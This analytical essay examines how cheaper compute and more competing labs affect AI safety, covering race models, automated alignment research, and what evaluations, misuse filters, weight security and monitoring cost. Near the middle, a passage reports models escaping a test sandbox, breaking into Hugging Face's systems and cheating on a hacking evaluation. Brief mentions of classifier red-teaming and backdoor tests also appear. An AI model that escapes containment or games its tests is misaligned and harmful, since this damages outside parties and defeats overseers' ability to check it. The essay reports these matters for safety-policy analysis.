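Jensen and colleagues' model does not include attackers, who can also buy cheap chips. Canale's figure of 0.60 assumes an attack of fixed strength. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* finds that if attackers and defenders both double their compute, attacks succeed more often at every model size studied, although the trend suggests that much larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

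### If the bottleneck is people

Jensen and colleagues left labour out of the model, partly for simplicity and partly because labs can buy more chips sooner than they can find more researchers. The second reason is a problem if safety work depends mainly on people, because extra compute would then do little for safety (a low α) but would still improve performance.

If α is 0.1 instead of ½ in the low-tax example, with the number of safety staff unchanged, halving the price of compute raises the total risk of disaster from 9.75 to 10.6 percent rather than lowering it to 8.75 percent. When α is 0.1, cheaper compute is harmful for any θ above 0.2.

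In this version, safety takes about 7 percent of compute spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, based on rough labels for a single week. The similarity between the two figures is weak evidence for a low α, because a lab that expected little harm would also spend little on safety. The paper's own model assumes, even less favourably, that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not the amount. Under that assumption, a lab that doubled its compute and kept the share constant would speed up capability research but learn nothing extra about safety.

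People seem to be the main constraint on some of this work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is currently "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Cheaper compute lets each researcher run more experiments, but it doesn't increase the number of researchers. If few are available, offering higher salaries mostly moves them from one lab to another.

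Cheaper computing may replace some of safety researchers' labour. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one it closed. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

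In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. On the seven faults for which people had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. People still had to choose the tests.

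Agents therefore raise α for problems with a clear score, but they also raise β, perhaps by more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability research mostly has such scores, since a lab can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment research, it argues, has to rely on indirect signs of how a model would behave when the stakes are real, and people are bad at judging how strong that evidence is. If that is right, cheap compute will automate performance work sooner than safety work.

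Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from carrying out experiments to designing good tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents create benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. For now, a lab with plenty of cheap chips would still have to employ someone who knows what to test for.

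## What more labs do to each lab's spending on safety

Cheaper chips also bring in new labs, and each new rival changes how much the others gain by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model on which much of the later work builds. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, so taking more precaution makes a team less likely to win. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe one, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

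Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. In equilibrium every team then chooses

s = μ/(ne)

or full precaution, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are fully careful, but four teams accept a 50 percent chance of disaster and eight accept 75 percent. If enmity is only ½, four teams are fully careful too. Extra teams do the most damage when μ is small, because precaution then decides the race more than skill does. *Racing to the Precipice* has a less obvious result as well, which is that the danger rises the more the teams know about each other.

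### One pool of resources, more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precaution slows development but requires no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats precaution as a budget decision. Firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom". If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

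When the number of firms rises above a critical level, they also go from expecting to gain from the arrival of AGI to expecting to lose, but they race anyway. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Let s now be the chance that AGI is safe, and let the prize be worth 1. Doom costs each firm d. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth

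s/n − (1 − s)d

to each of n equal firms. The first term shrinks as firms join, since each has a smaller chance of the prize, but the second does not. The critical number is the one at which the two terms cancel out.

A small example with invented numbers gives the same result. In it, a disaster would harm each firm as much as winning the prize would benefit it. The chance of disaster equals the share of resources that firms put into speed, so a firm that spends everything on speed is certain to cause one if it wins. An industry that put everything into speed would take a year on average to reach AGI, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

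| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed (= chance of doom) | The same, if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 29.9% |

The critical number of firms here is three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal in their model. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more.

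Two motives affect how fast a firm moves. It cares about when AGI arrives, and it wants to win the prize before its rivals do. When every firm has plenty of resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does, so the first motive matters less. With one or two firms, that motive pushes them to hurry, so weakening it frees resources for safety. With four or more, firms would rather AGI came later, which makes them hold back. But when its rivals have plenty of resources, a firm delays AGI very little by holding back, so it does so less.

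Cheaper chips give each lab more compute and let more labs in. These two effects on risk work against each other if there are fewer labs than the critical number, but add up if there are more. Nobody has measured the critical number for real labs, and in the example it depends heavily on how much a firm thinks it would lose in a disaster.

Dziuda draws the practical conclusion that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

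### How fast three labs race

Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when an AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slower usually lowers the risk because it gives safety research more time.

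Lab n's payoff is

U = e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B)

H is the industry's total hazard over the period, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. T is the lab's arrival date and r is a monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. B is what the lab is worth if everyone survives, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it, which rises with a head start.

A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the month cuts the hazard by enough. For N equal labs, Gan shows that the required cut is

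Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain and κ measures how much a head start helps. With three labs this comes to 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.50 comes from the hazard each lab ignores, because a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake and a lab counts only its own. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all labs, nobody can gain on anyone else, and the required cut is just r, or 0.25 percent.

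| | Required cut in hazard per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, not a prediction. The model produces the 69 months and the rows for two and four labs, and these results depend on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points rather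 than 69. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs spend half their compute on capability research.

The table is also based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given pace is the same however many labs there are. Gan tries the opposite assumption too, that each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Under that assumption, the required cut is about 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each one races slightly less hard because its chance of winning the prize is getting small. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested, because there are more sources of danger.

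One lab's restraint achieves little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. More safety spending helps, but labs take back part of the benefit: when Gan raises the safety share of all three labs to 25 percent, they put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls to 54 percent. (The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.)

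Gan also finds, more surprisingly, that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move everyone towards the same danger. Gan lists three reasons why real releases fall short of this: they come late, which gives the publisher a head start; labs keep some research private; and findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out misuse, since Gan treats the danger as misalignment. Full publication would help a 40-person lab with no safety team as much as it helps anyone, so the result is a poor argument for open release in a world with many labs.

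### When a third rival makes things safer

Not every model implies that more rivals are worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), published a year before Polborn's joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, two is usually the worst number of players. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. The players all face the same danger threshold, but none of them knows where it is. If any player crosses it, all of them lose 1. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chances of winning it.

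In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players choose the same level of restriction. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up chances of winning and makes nobody safer. The common level depends only on the most reckless player, the one who values the prize most. For that player, the pull towards looser restrictions is proportional to

πα(N − 1) / (N(N + π))

where π is now the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how decisive a technical lead is. With π = ½ and α = 1, this gives 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten. A small lead over one rival often decides the contest, whereas a small lead over nine rarely does. Two is the worst number whenever π is below 1, that is, whenever the most reckless player values the prize less than it fears the catastrophe. With π = 3 the worst number is three.

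The disagreement with the other models comes mostly from the shared threshold. If four labs all stop at the same point, a fifth lab that stops there too adds no risk in Polborn's model but adds a new source of hazard in Gan's second version. A shared threshold suits a danger that comes from the technology itself, such as a level of capability beyond which nobody can control an AI. It is a poor fit for ordinary lapses, such as a stolen model or a skipped test, which can happen at each lab separately. Even in Polborn's model, new labs are harmless only if none of them is more reckless than the existing labs, and the larger the group, the more reckless its most reckless member is likely to be. The model also always has an equilibrium in which every lab drops all restrictions.

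Restraint can also last without any rule if rivals watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of getting ahead of safety is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At medium risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high risk the racing equilibrium disappears. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse about information, but in their model teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, but twenty would probably find it harder to watch each other.

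None of these models accounts for large differences in resources between labs. Gan gives every new lab as much compute as the existing ones, and the formulas above treat all players as equals. But cheap chips would mostly bring in labs with budgets hundreds of times smaller than the leaders'. If a 40-person lab reaches the capability that OpenAI had two years ago, OpenAI has little reason to cut its safety work in response. So the race models mainly describe what happens when another lab joins the leading group, and forecasts of model counts suggest that this group will stay small. The small labs may well race each other for smaller prizes.

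### People playing the race

Real labs can't be assigned rivals at random, so direct evidence comes from games. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After round five, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

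The winner could also lose all of its earnings to a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

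The opponent's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 2.4 times as high in one version of the analysis and 1.9 times as high in a fuller one. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time, odds 1.9 times as high mean choosing it 66 percent of the time.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in the version that leaves out the player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions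 had failed. The game gives better support for the claim that people copy a rival's risk-taking than for the claim that they take risks when they fall behind.

Labs could plausibly copy each other as the players did, since executives watch what rivals release. But a lab has a board, lawyers and customers, and far more at stake than £2. In the game, a setback harms only the winner, whereas people worry about AI mainly because it could harm outsiders. Every race also had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding more competitors.

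*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with two to five language-model players and found no consistent relation between group size and Unsafe play. The pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the same game could change their choices. The results apply to those models and prompts, and the study did not test how group size affects human decision-makers.

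### The chance that at least one lab slips

More labs can raise the risk even if no lab changes its behaviour. Suppose each lab has a 5 percent chance of a serious lapse in a given year, such as releasing a dangerous model without adequate tests. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one among n labs is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 19 percent for 4 labs, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. To keep the total at 5 percent with 20 labs, each would have to get its own chance down to about a quarter of 1 percent.

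The number of labs can matter more here than the pressure of the race. If competition among four labs doubled each one's chance of a lapse to 10 percent, the chance of at least one lapse would be 34 percent. Going from 4 careful labs to 20 equally careful ones would raise that chance more than the doubling does. But the calculation only counts labs whose models could cause serious damage, so sixteen new labs with harmless models would add nothing to the total, however badly they ran their tests.

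The assumption that labs' lapses are independent is also a strong one. Labs train on similar data, use the same published methods and tests, and sometimes start from the same open-weight model, so one flaw can affect many of them. Suppose that 3 percentage points of each lab's 5 percent chance of a lapse come from a shared flaw that would hit every lab at once, and the rest from its own mistakes. The chance of at least one lapse is then 11 percent for 4 labs and 36 percent for 20. If all lapses had the same cause, the chance would stay at 5 percent for any number of labs.

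That makes correlation look better than it is. With 20 labs, the expected number of lapses is one a year whether or not the lapses are correlated. Independent lapses come one or two at a time, while perfectly correlated lapses are rare but happen at all 20 labs at once. Correlation reduces the expected harm only if the first disaster does most of the damage. If two disasters are twice as bad as one, the expected harm stays the same.

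Correlated risks also change what labs choose to do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI now or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. When the firms' technologies carry similar risks, a premature rush to release becomes more likely, because going first gains the most when both products are safe, and that happens more often if they are safe or unsafe together. However, similar risks can also make a firm wait, because it can learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe. If testing is poor, both firms may wait, each hoping the other will go first. Choi and colleagues count this waiting as a loss to the firms when early release would have raised their joint profits.

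A related problem arises even if every lab is careful and means well. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several labs must each decide whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, and one release is enough to affect everyone. Each lab estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. These estimates contain errors, and the lab with the most optimistic estimate publishes.

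If publishing would be harmful, and the typical error in a lab's estimate of the harm (one standard deviation) is as large as the harm itself, a single lab would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. With 5 labs judging independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. Better motives don't fix this, but it would help if each lab treated the others' decisions not to publish as evidence against publishing, or if the labs decided as a group. The unilateralist's curse mostly applies to decisions that nobody can reverse. A lab that serves its model through its own website can withdraw it after a mistake, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

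### Customers, imitation and new entrants

The argument that more labs would be good for safety relies on customer demand. If a bank refuses to buy a model that leaks data, labs that want its business have to compete on safety, and extra rivals increase that competition. The safety tax is then low or negative. This argument applies well to product safety but less well to weapons misuse, because the customer who pays for a model is usually not the victim.

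Imitation also helps, because once one lab has found a cheap way to make models refuse dangerous requests, others can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. If a catastrophe would hurt every lab, the inventor also benefits when its rivals adopt the method. With more labs, there are more chances for one to find such a method. But a lab that can copy has less reason to pay for its own research, and rivals will copy only methods with a low safety tax.

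One lab's caution might spread to others. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of labs. When one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it. With two labs, the rival always follows. The prize must be more than 3 times that worth with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. A lab that hopes to lead others toward safety by example therefore has a better chance in a small industry.

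Customers and the public may also hold new labs to a lower standard than established ones. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies a market in which a newcomer can avoid reputational damage from an insufficiently safe model more easily than an established company can. The newcomer therefore gives up less performance for safety than the established company does, and can match its performance with far less training data. The proof covers a simplified kind of model (linear regression with two goals), not language models.

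In their account, the weaker demand for safety lowers the barrier to entry, beyond any effect of cheap chips. It also affects which labs enter. If newcomers catch up partly by skimping on safety, a small lab that pays for a full safety programme gives up one of its few advantages over the large ones. Customer pressure would then be strongest on the labs that already have safety teams.

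## What each kind of safety work costs

A lab that cuts safety work to keep up with rivals can save a little or a lot, depending on which work it cuts. One run of an automated test can cost less than $1,000, while a security team able to keep out organised criminals needs at least two dozen people.

Staff are the main cost for most of these jobs. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that a technical employee at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, costs about $350,000 a year in total. That is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. Senior researchers would cost more, because labs compete for them. Compute is only about 7 percent of the budget IFP estimated for CAISI, so cheaper chips would save such a body very little.

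### Tests for dangerous abilities

Engineers design tasks that stand in for a danger, such as breaking into a practice network, and build the software that lets a model attempt them. Then they run the model and review what it did. IFP notes that this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

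Most public prices are for general benchmarks, but tests for dangerous abilities often also have an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) work through a long task. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The best models cost far more to test. In *EarthVerse* (2026), running a single benchmark on natural hazards cost $3,272 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 85 points, and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74. These are list prices, and a lab pays less to run its own model.

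A lab learns little from one run, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a single run misses the ability 90 percent of the time, and eight runs still miss it 43 percent of the time. Repeating runs also multiplies the cost. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once cost about $40,000 in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Testers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of 3.5 at most. Even that saving is less useful for safety work, where whether a model has passed a danger threshold matters more than how it ranks.

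If a lab runs ten tests at $3,000 per run, eight times each, at three points in a model's development, it spends 10 × $3,000 × 8 × 3 = $720,000. A lab with a cheaper model, which can run a set of eight tests for $800, spends $800 × 8 × 3 = $19,200 to run the set eight times at each of three points. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of benchmarking is rising even though the price of reaching any given score is falling. They attribute the rise to demand for larger models that reason at greater length.

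Building a test costs more than running it. METR's RE-Bench, which measures how well agents do AI research, takes $140 to $840 of chip time per pass. For comparison, METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, those attempts would cost up to about $85,000, though other labs can reuse the results for free. IFP's budget for CAISI also allots more to developing tests and standards ($24.6 million a year) than to running tests and monitoring the field ($13.7 million).

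IFP expects a finished test to last for many years, which looks optimistic given that many frontier models have outgrown the existing hacking tests, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. The test would lose much of its value once models had trained on the answers.

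Strong models also need to be tested in a secure place. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment through an unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A small lab with a model this capable could do harm just by testing it carelessly.

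### Trials with people and outside testers

The cost of an uplift trial depends mainly on how many participants it needs. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete some step towards a weapon without the model and 30 percent can with it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the model raises the success rate only to 20 percent, the trial needs about 199 in each group.

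Paying 124 people $50 an hour for 20 hours each costs $124,000. Employing two researchers for half a year to design and run the trial adds $350,000, for a total of about $470,000. These hours and wages are assumptions. Work in a real laboratory would cost more because it needs space, materials and supervision. A trial that has to detect a small effect could cost twice as much.

Outside testers look for what the lab's own staff missed. Five of them working for six weeks cost about $200,000 at IFP's rate, whether the lab, a charity or a government pays. They may not get six weeks, though. Some told Axios that they now get days, down from weeks, and that they often share one connection to the model, with a cap on use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because labs grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the labs.

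Government testing bodies are small next to the labs they examine. CAISI has about $15 million a year. IFP thinks CAISI would need $26 million to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do the full job. After IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and compute, these three budgets would pay for about 33, 57 and 185 people respectively. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave CAISI the same share of government spending as Britain gives the UK AI Security Institute.

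### Filters against misuse

The running cost of misuse filters has fallen further than that of any other part of safety work. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are smaller models that watch conversations and stop those that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an implementation of that system with three successors. It reported costs relative to the old system, so the second column below shows its figures multiplied by 23.7 percent.

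| Version | Added running cost (estimate) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 24% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| A cheap filter first, a better one for suspicious cases | 6.6% | 5 | 569,000 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity first, then a filter | 0.8% | 1 | 198,000 |

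Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the last figure at about 1 percent. The probe saves computing power by reusing calculations the model has already made and sending only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the more compute-intensive filter.

A small lab might not get the added running cost down to 1 percent. Anthropic was guarding large models with a filter built on a much smaller model. If a lab's main model is no bigger than its filter, checking 5.5 percent of traffic adds about 5.5 percent to the running cost, which is still affordable.

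Building the filter and showing that it works are harder. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, 15 of whom worked on infrastructure or monitoring, though it doesn't report how much time they spent on this. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, which would cost $260,000 at $150 an hour. Even this much testing is weak evidence that the newest version is the strongest. If attackers found serious weaknesses at the same rate as in the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. A lab that could afford only a tenth of the attempts would find no serious weaknesses in the oldest system 69 percent of the time, and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

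### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its filters. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 specialists and described five levels of security and the minimum team needed for most of them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person may be enough |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A team on call at all hours, in-house or hired |
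| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | About 100 or more |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | No figure |

At $350,000 a person, the smallest team for level 3 costs $8.4 million a year and the smallest for level 4 costs $35 million. The 5 percent rule matters only above 480 employees, so the cost is the same for all smaller labs. RAND gives no prices for equipment, but says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Level 3 requires machines that only the lab uses and an elite outside team to attack its defences. Level 4 requires the lab to have its own rooms and special hardware, which RAND suspects standard cloud services can't offer.

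A small lab can more easily limit who has access to its weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and a lab of 30 people already meets that condition. But being small doesn't make a lab's outside attackers any less skilled.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible. By August 2026 it had changed its view for data centres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology can meet the standard, but only with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those restrictions might suit a government, but they would hardly suit a start-up that updates its product every week.

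### Monitoring, incidents and alignment research

Monitoring a released model also takes staff. Anthropic's latest filter stops 0.05 percent of traffic, or 500 conversations in every million. If staff check one in ten of these for ten minutes each, every million daily conversations would take a little over eight hours of checking a day, seven days a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

Incident response requires a minimum number of staff. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, at a cost of $1.75 million a year. A team of 24 security staff can cover this alongside its other duties. A smaller lab can hire an outside firm, as RAND allows at level 2.

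The cost of alignment research has no obvious upper limit. IFP makes a similar point about tests for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack. These are unsolved research problems, and a testing body could add many more staff before returns diminished.

### What a lab can leave out

What a lab can safely skip depends on how capable its model is.

| Work | What drives the cost | Weak model | Strong model |
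|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Once per lab, then regular updates | Use public tests | Needed |
| Running tests | Each model | Needed, but cheap | Needed |
| Uplift trial | Each large gain in ability | Skip | Needed unless simpler tests rule out danger |
| Outside testing | Each model | Skip | Needed |
| Weapons filters | Once to build, then per user | Skip | Needed |
| Security | Once per lab, more for dangerous models | Level 1 | Level 3 or higher |
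| Monitoring | Per user | Light | Needed |
| Alignment research | Open-ended | Skip | Optional, but not tests for deception |

A lab with a weak model still has to run the tests that show the model is weak. Some labs do little even of this testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine labs and gave an F for risk assessment to four of them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

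### A yearly budget for three labs

Suppose three labs have 30, 300 and 5,000 employees and yearly budgets of $25 million, $300 million and $10 billion. All three train models of similar, near-frontier ability, which the smallest could probably manage only by building on other labs' work. The estimate has six parts:

1. Each lab has a core team of nine. Four people build and run tests, four build filters, and one leads the team and writes up the case for each release. They cost 9 × $350,000 = $3.15 million.
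2. Each major model needs $720,000 of test runs, a $470,000 uplift trial, $200,000 of outside testing and $260,000 of attacks on its filters, or $1.65 million in all. The labs release one, two and five such models a year.
3. Security at level 3 takes 24, 24 and 250 people.
4. Filters add 1 percent to the cost of serving users, which takes a fifth of each budget.
5. The labs handle 1 million, 10 million and 100 million conversations a day, with 1.5 reviewers for each million.
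6. Each lab assigns 2 percent of its staff to alignment research. This is a choice, and a lab could spend nothing or ten times as much.

| Estimated yearly cost, $ million | 30 people | 300 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Work on each new model | 1.65 | 3.30 | 8.25 |
| Security staff | 8.40 | 8.40 | 87.50 |
| Running the filters | 0.05 | 0.60 | 20.00 |
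| Reviewers | 0.53 | 5.25 | 52.50 |
| Alignment research | 0.21 | 2.10 | 35.00 |
| Total | 14.0 | 22.8 | 206.4 |
| Share of the lab's budget | 56% | 7.6% | 2.1% |

The 30-person lab could not run this programme, which needs about 36 staff. For the 300-person lab, it would be a heavy but manageable burden. The figure for the largest lab is probably too low, since a lab that size would want more than nine people on tests and filters. All three totals leave out security equipment, legal paperwork and the chips for alignment research.

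Security accounts for 60 percent of the small lab's bill. If the lab settled for level 2 security, with two security staff and a hired on-call service that costs as much as a third employee, the total would fall to $6.6 million, or 27 percent of the budget. If the model were weak, the lab could manage with two testers, one security specialist and about $20,000 of test runs, for a total of $1.1 million, or 4 percent of the budget.

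Publishing the weights would also save money. The lab would no longer need weapons filters, reviewers or a large security team. With one security specialist to guard the model until release, it would spend $3.7 million, or 15 percent. If the model is strong, publishing it would leave the danger in place and remove the lab's means of controlling it, but the saving would still give a founder short of money a reason to publish.

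Cheaper chips would hardly change these totals. Test runs and filters make up about $770,000 of the small lab's $14 million, so halving the price of compute would cut its safety costs by less than 3 percent, though it would make training the model much cheaper. A new lab that enters the market because chips are cheap would therefore pay almost as much for safety work as it would have at the old prices.

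The estimate depends heavily on pay. If safety specialists cost $700,000 each, the full programme would exceed the small lab's entire budget.

### What AI tools already do

AI tools could lower the staff costs. The constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a model writes from a list of rules, so nobody has to collect thousands of real requests for help with weapons. Models can also grade test results. In PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, a small AI judge grades one attempt at the full set for $1,320, while a larger one would cost about $16,600. One pass of a coding benchmark can cost over $2,200, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a tool that could reduce this cost by predicting during an agent's run whether it will succeed, so that testers can stop early.

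The largest potential saving is in finding software flaws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks on previously unknown flaws for as little as $50 a run. The same kind of flaw costs at least $50,000 on the market that Canal described. The two prices aren't directly comparable because many runs find nothing, but the model would still be cheaper if more than one run in 1,000 succeeded. One frontier lab told Canal to let its model look for flaws on the open internet. That answer seems less reassuring after the break-in at Hugging Face.

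Red-teaming has worked best when people and automated tools were combined. Paid volunteers found no single attack that got full answers to every question past Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage filter. Experts outside the volunteer programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

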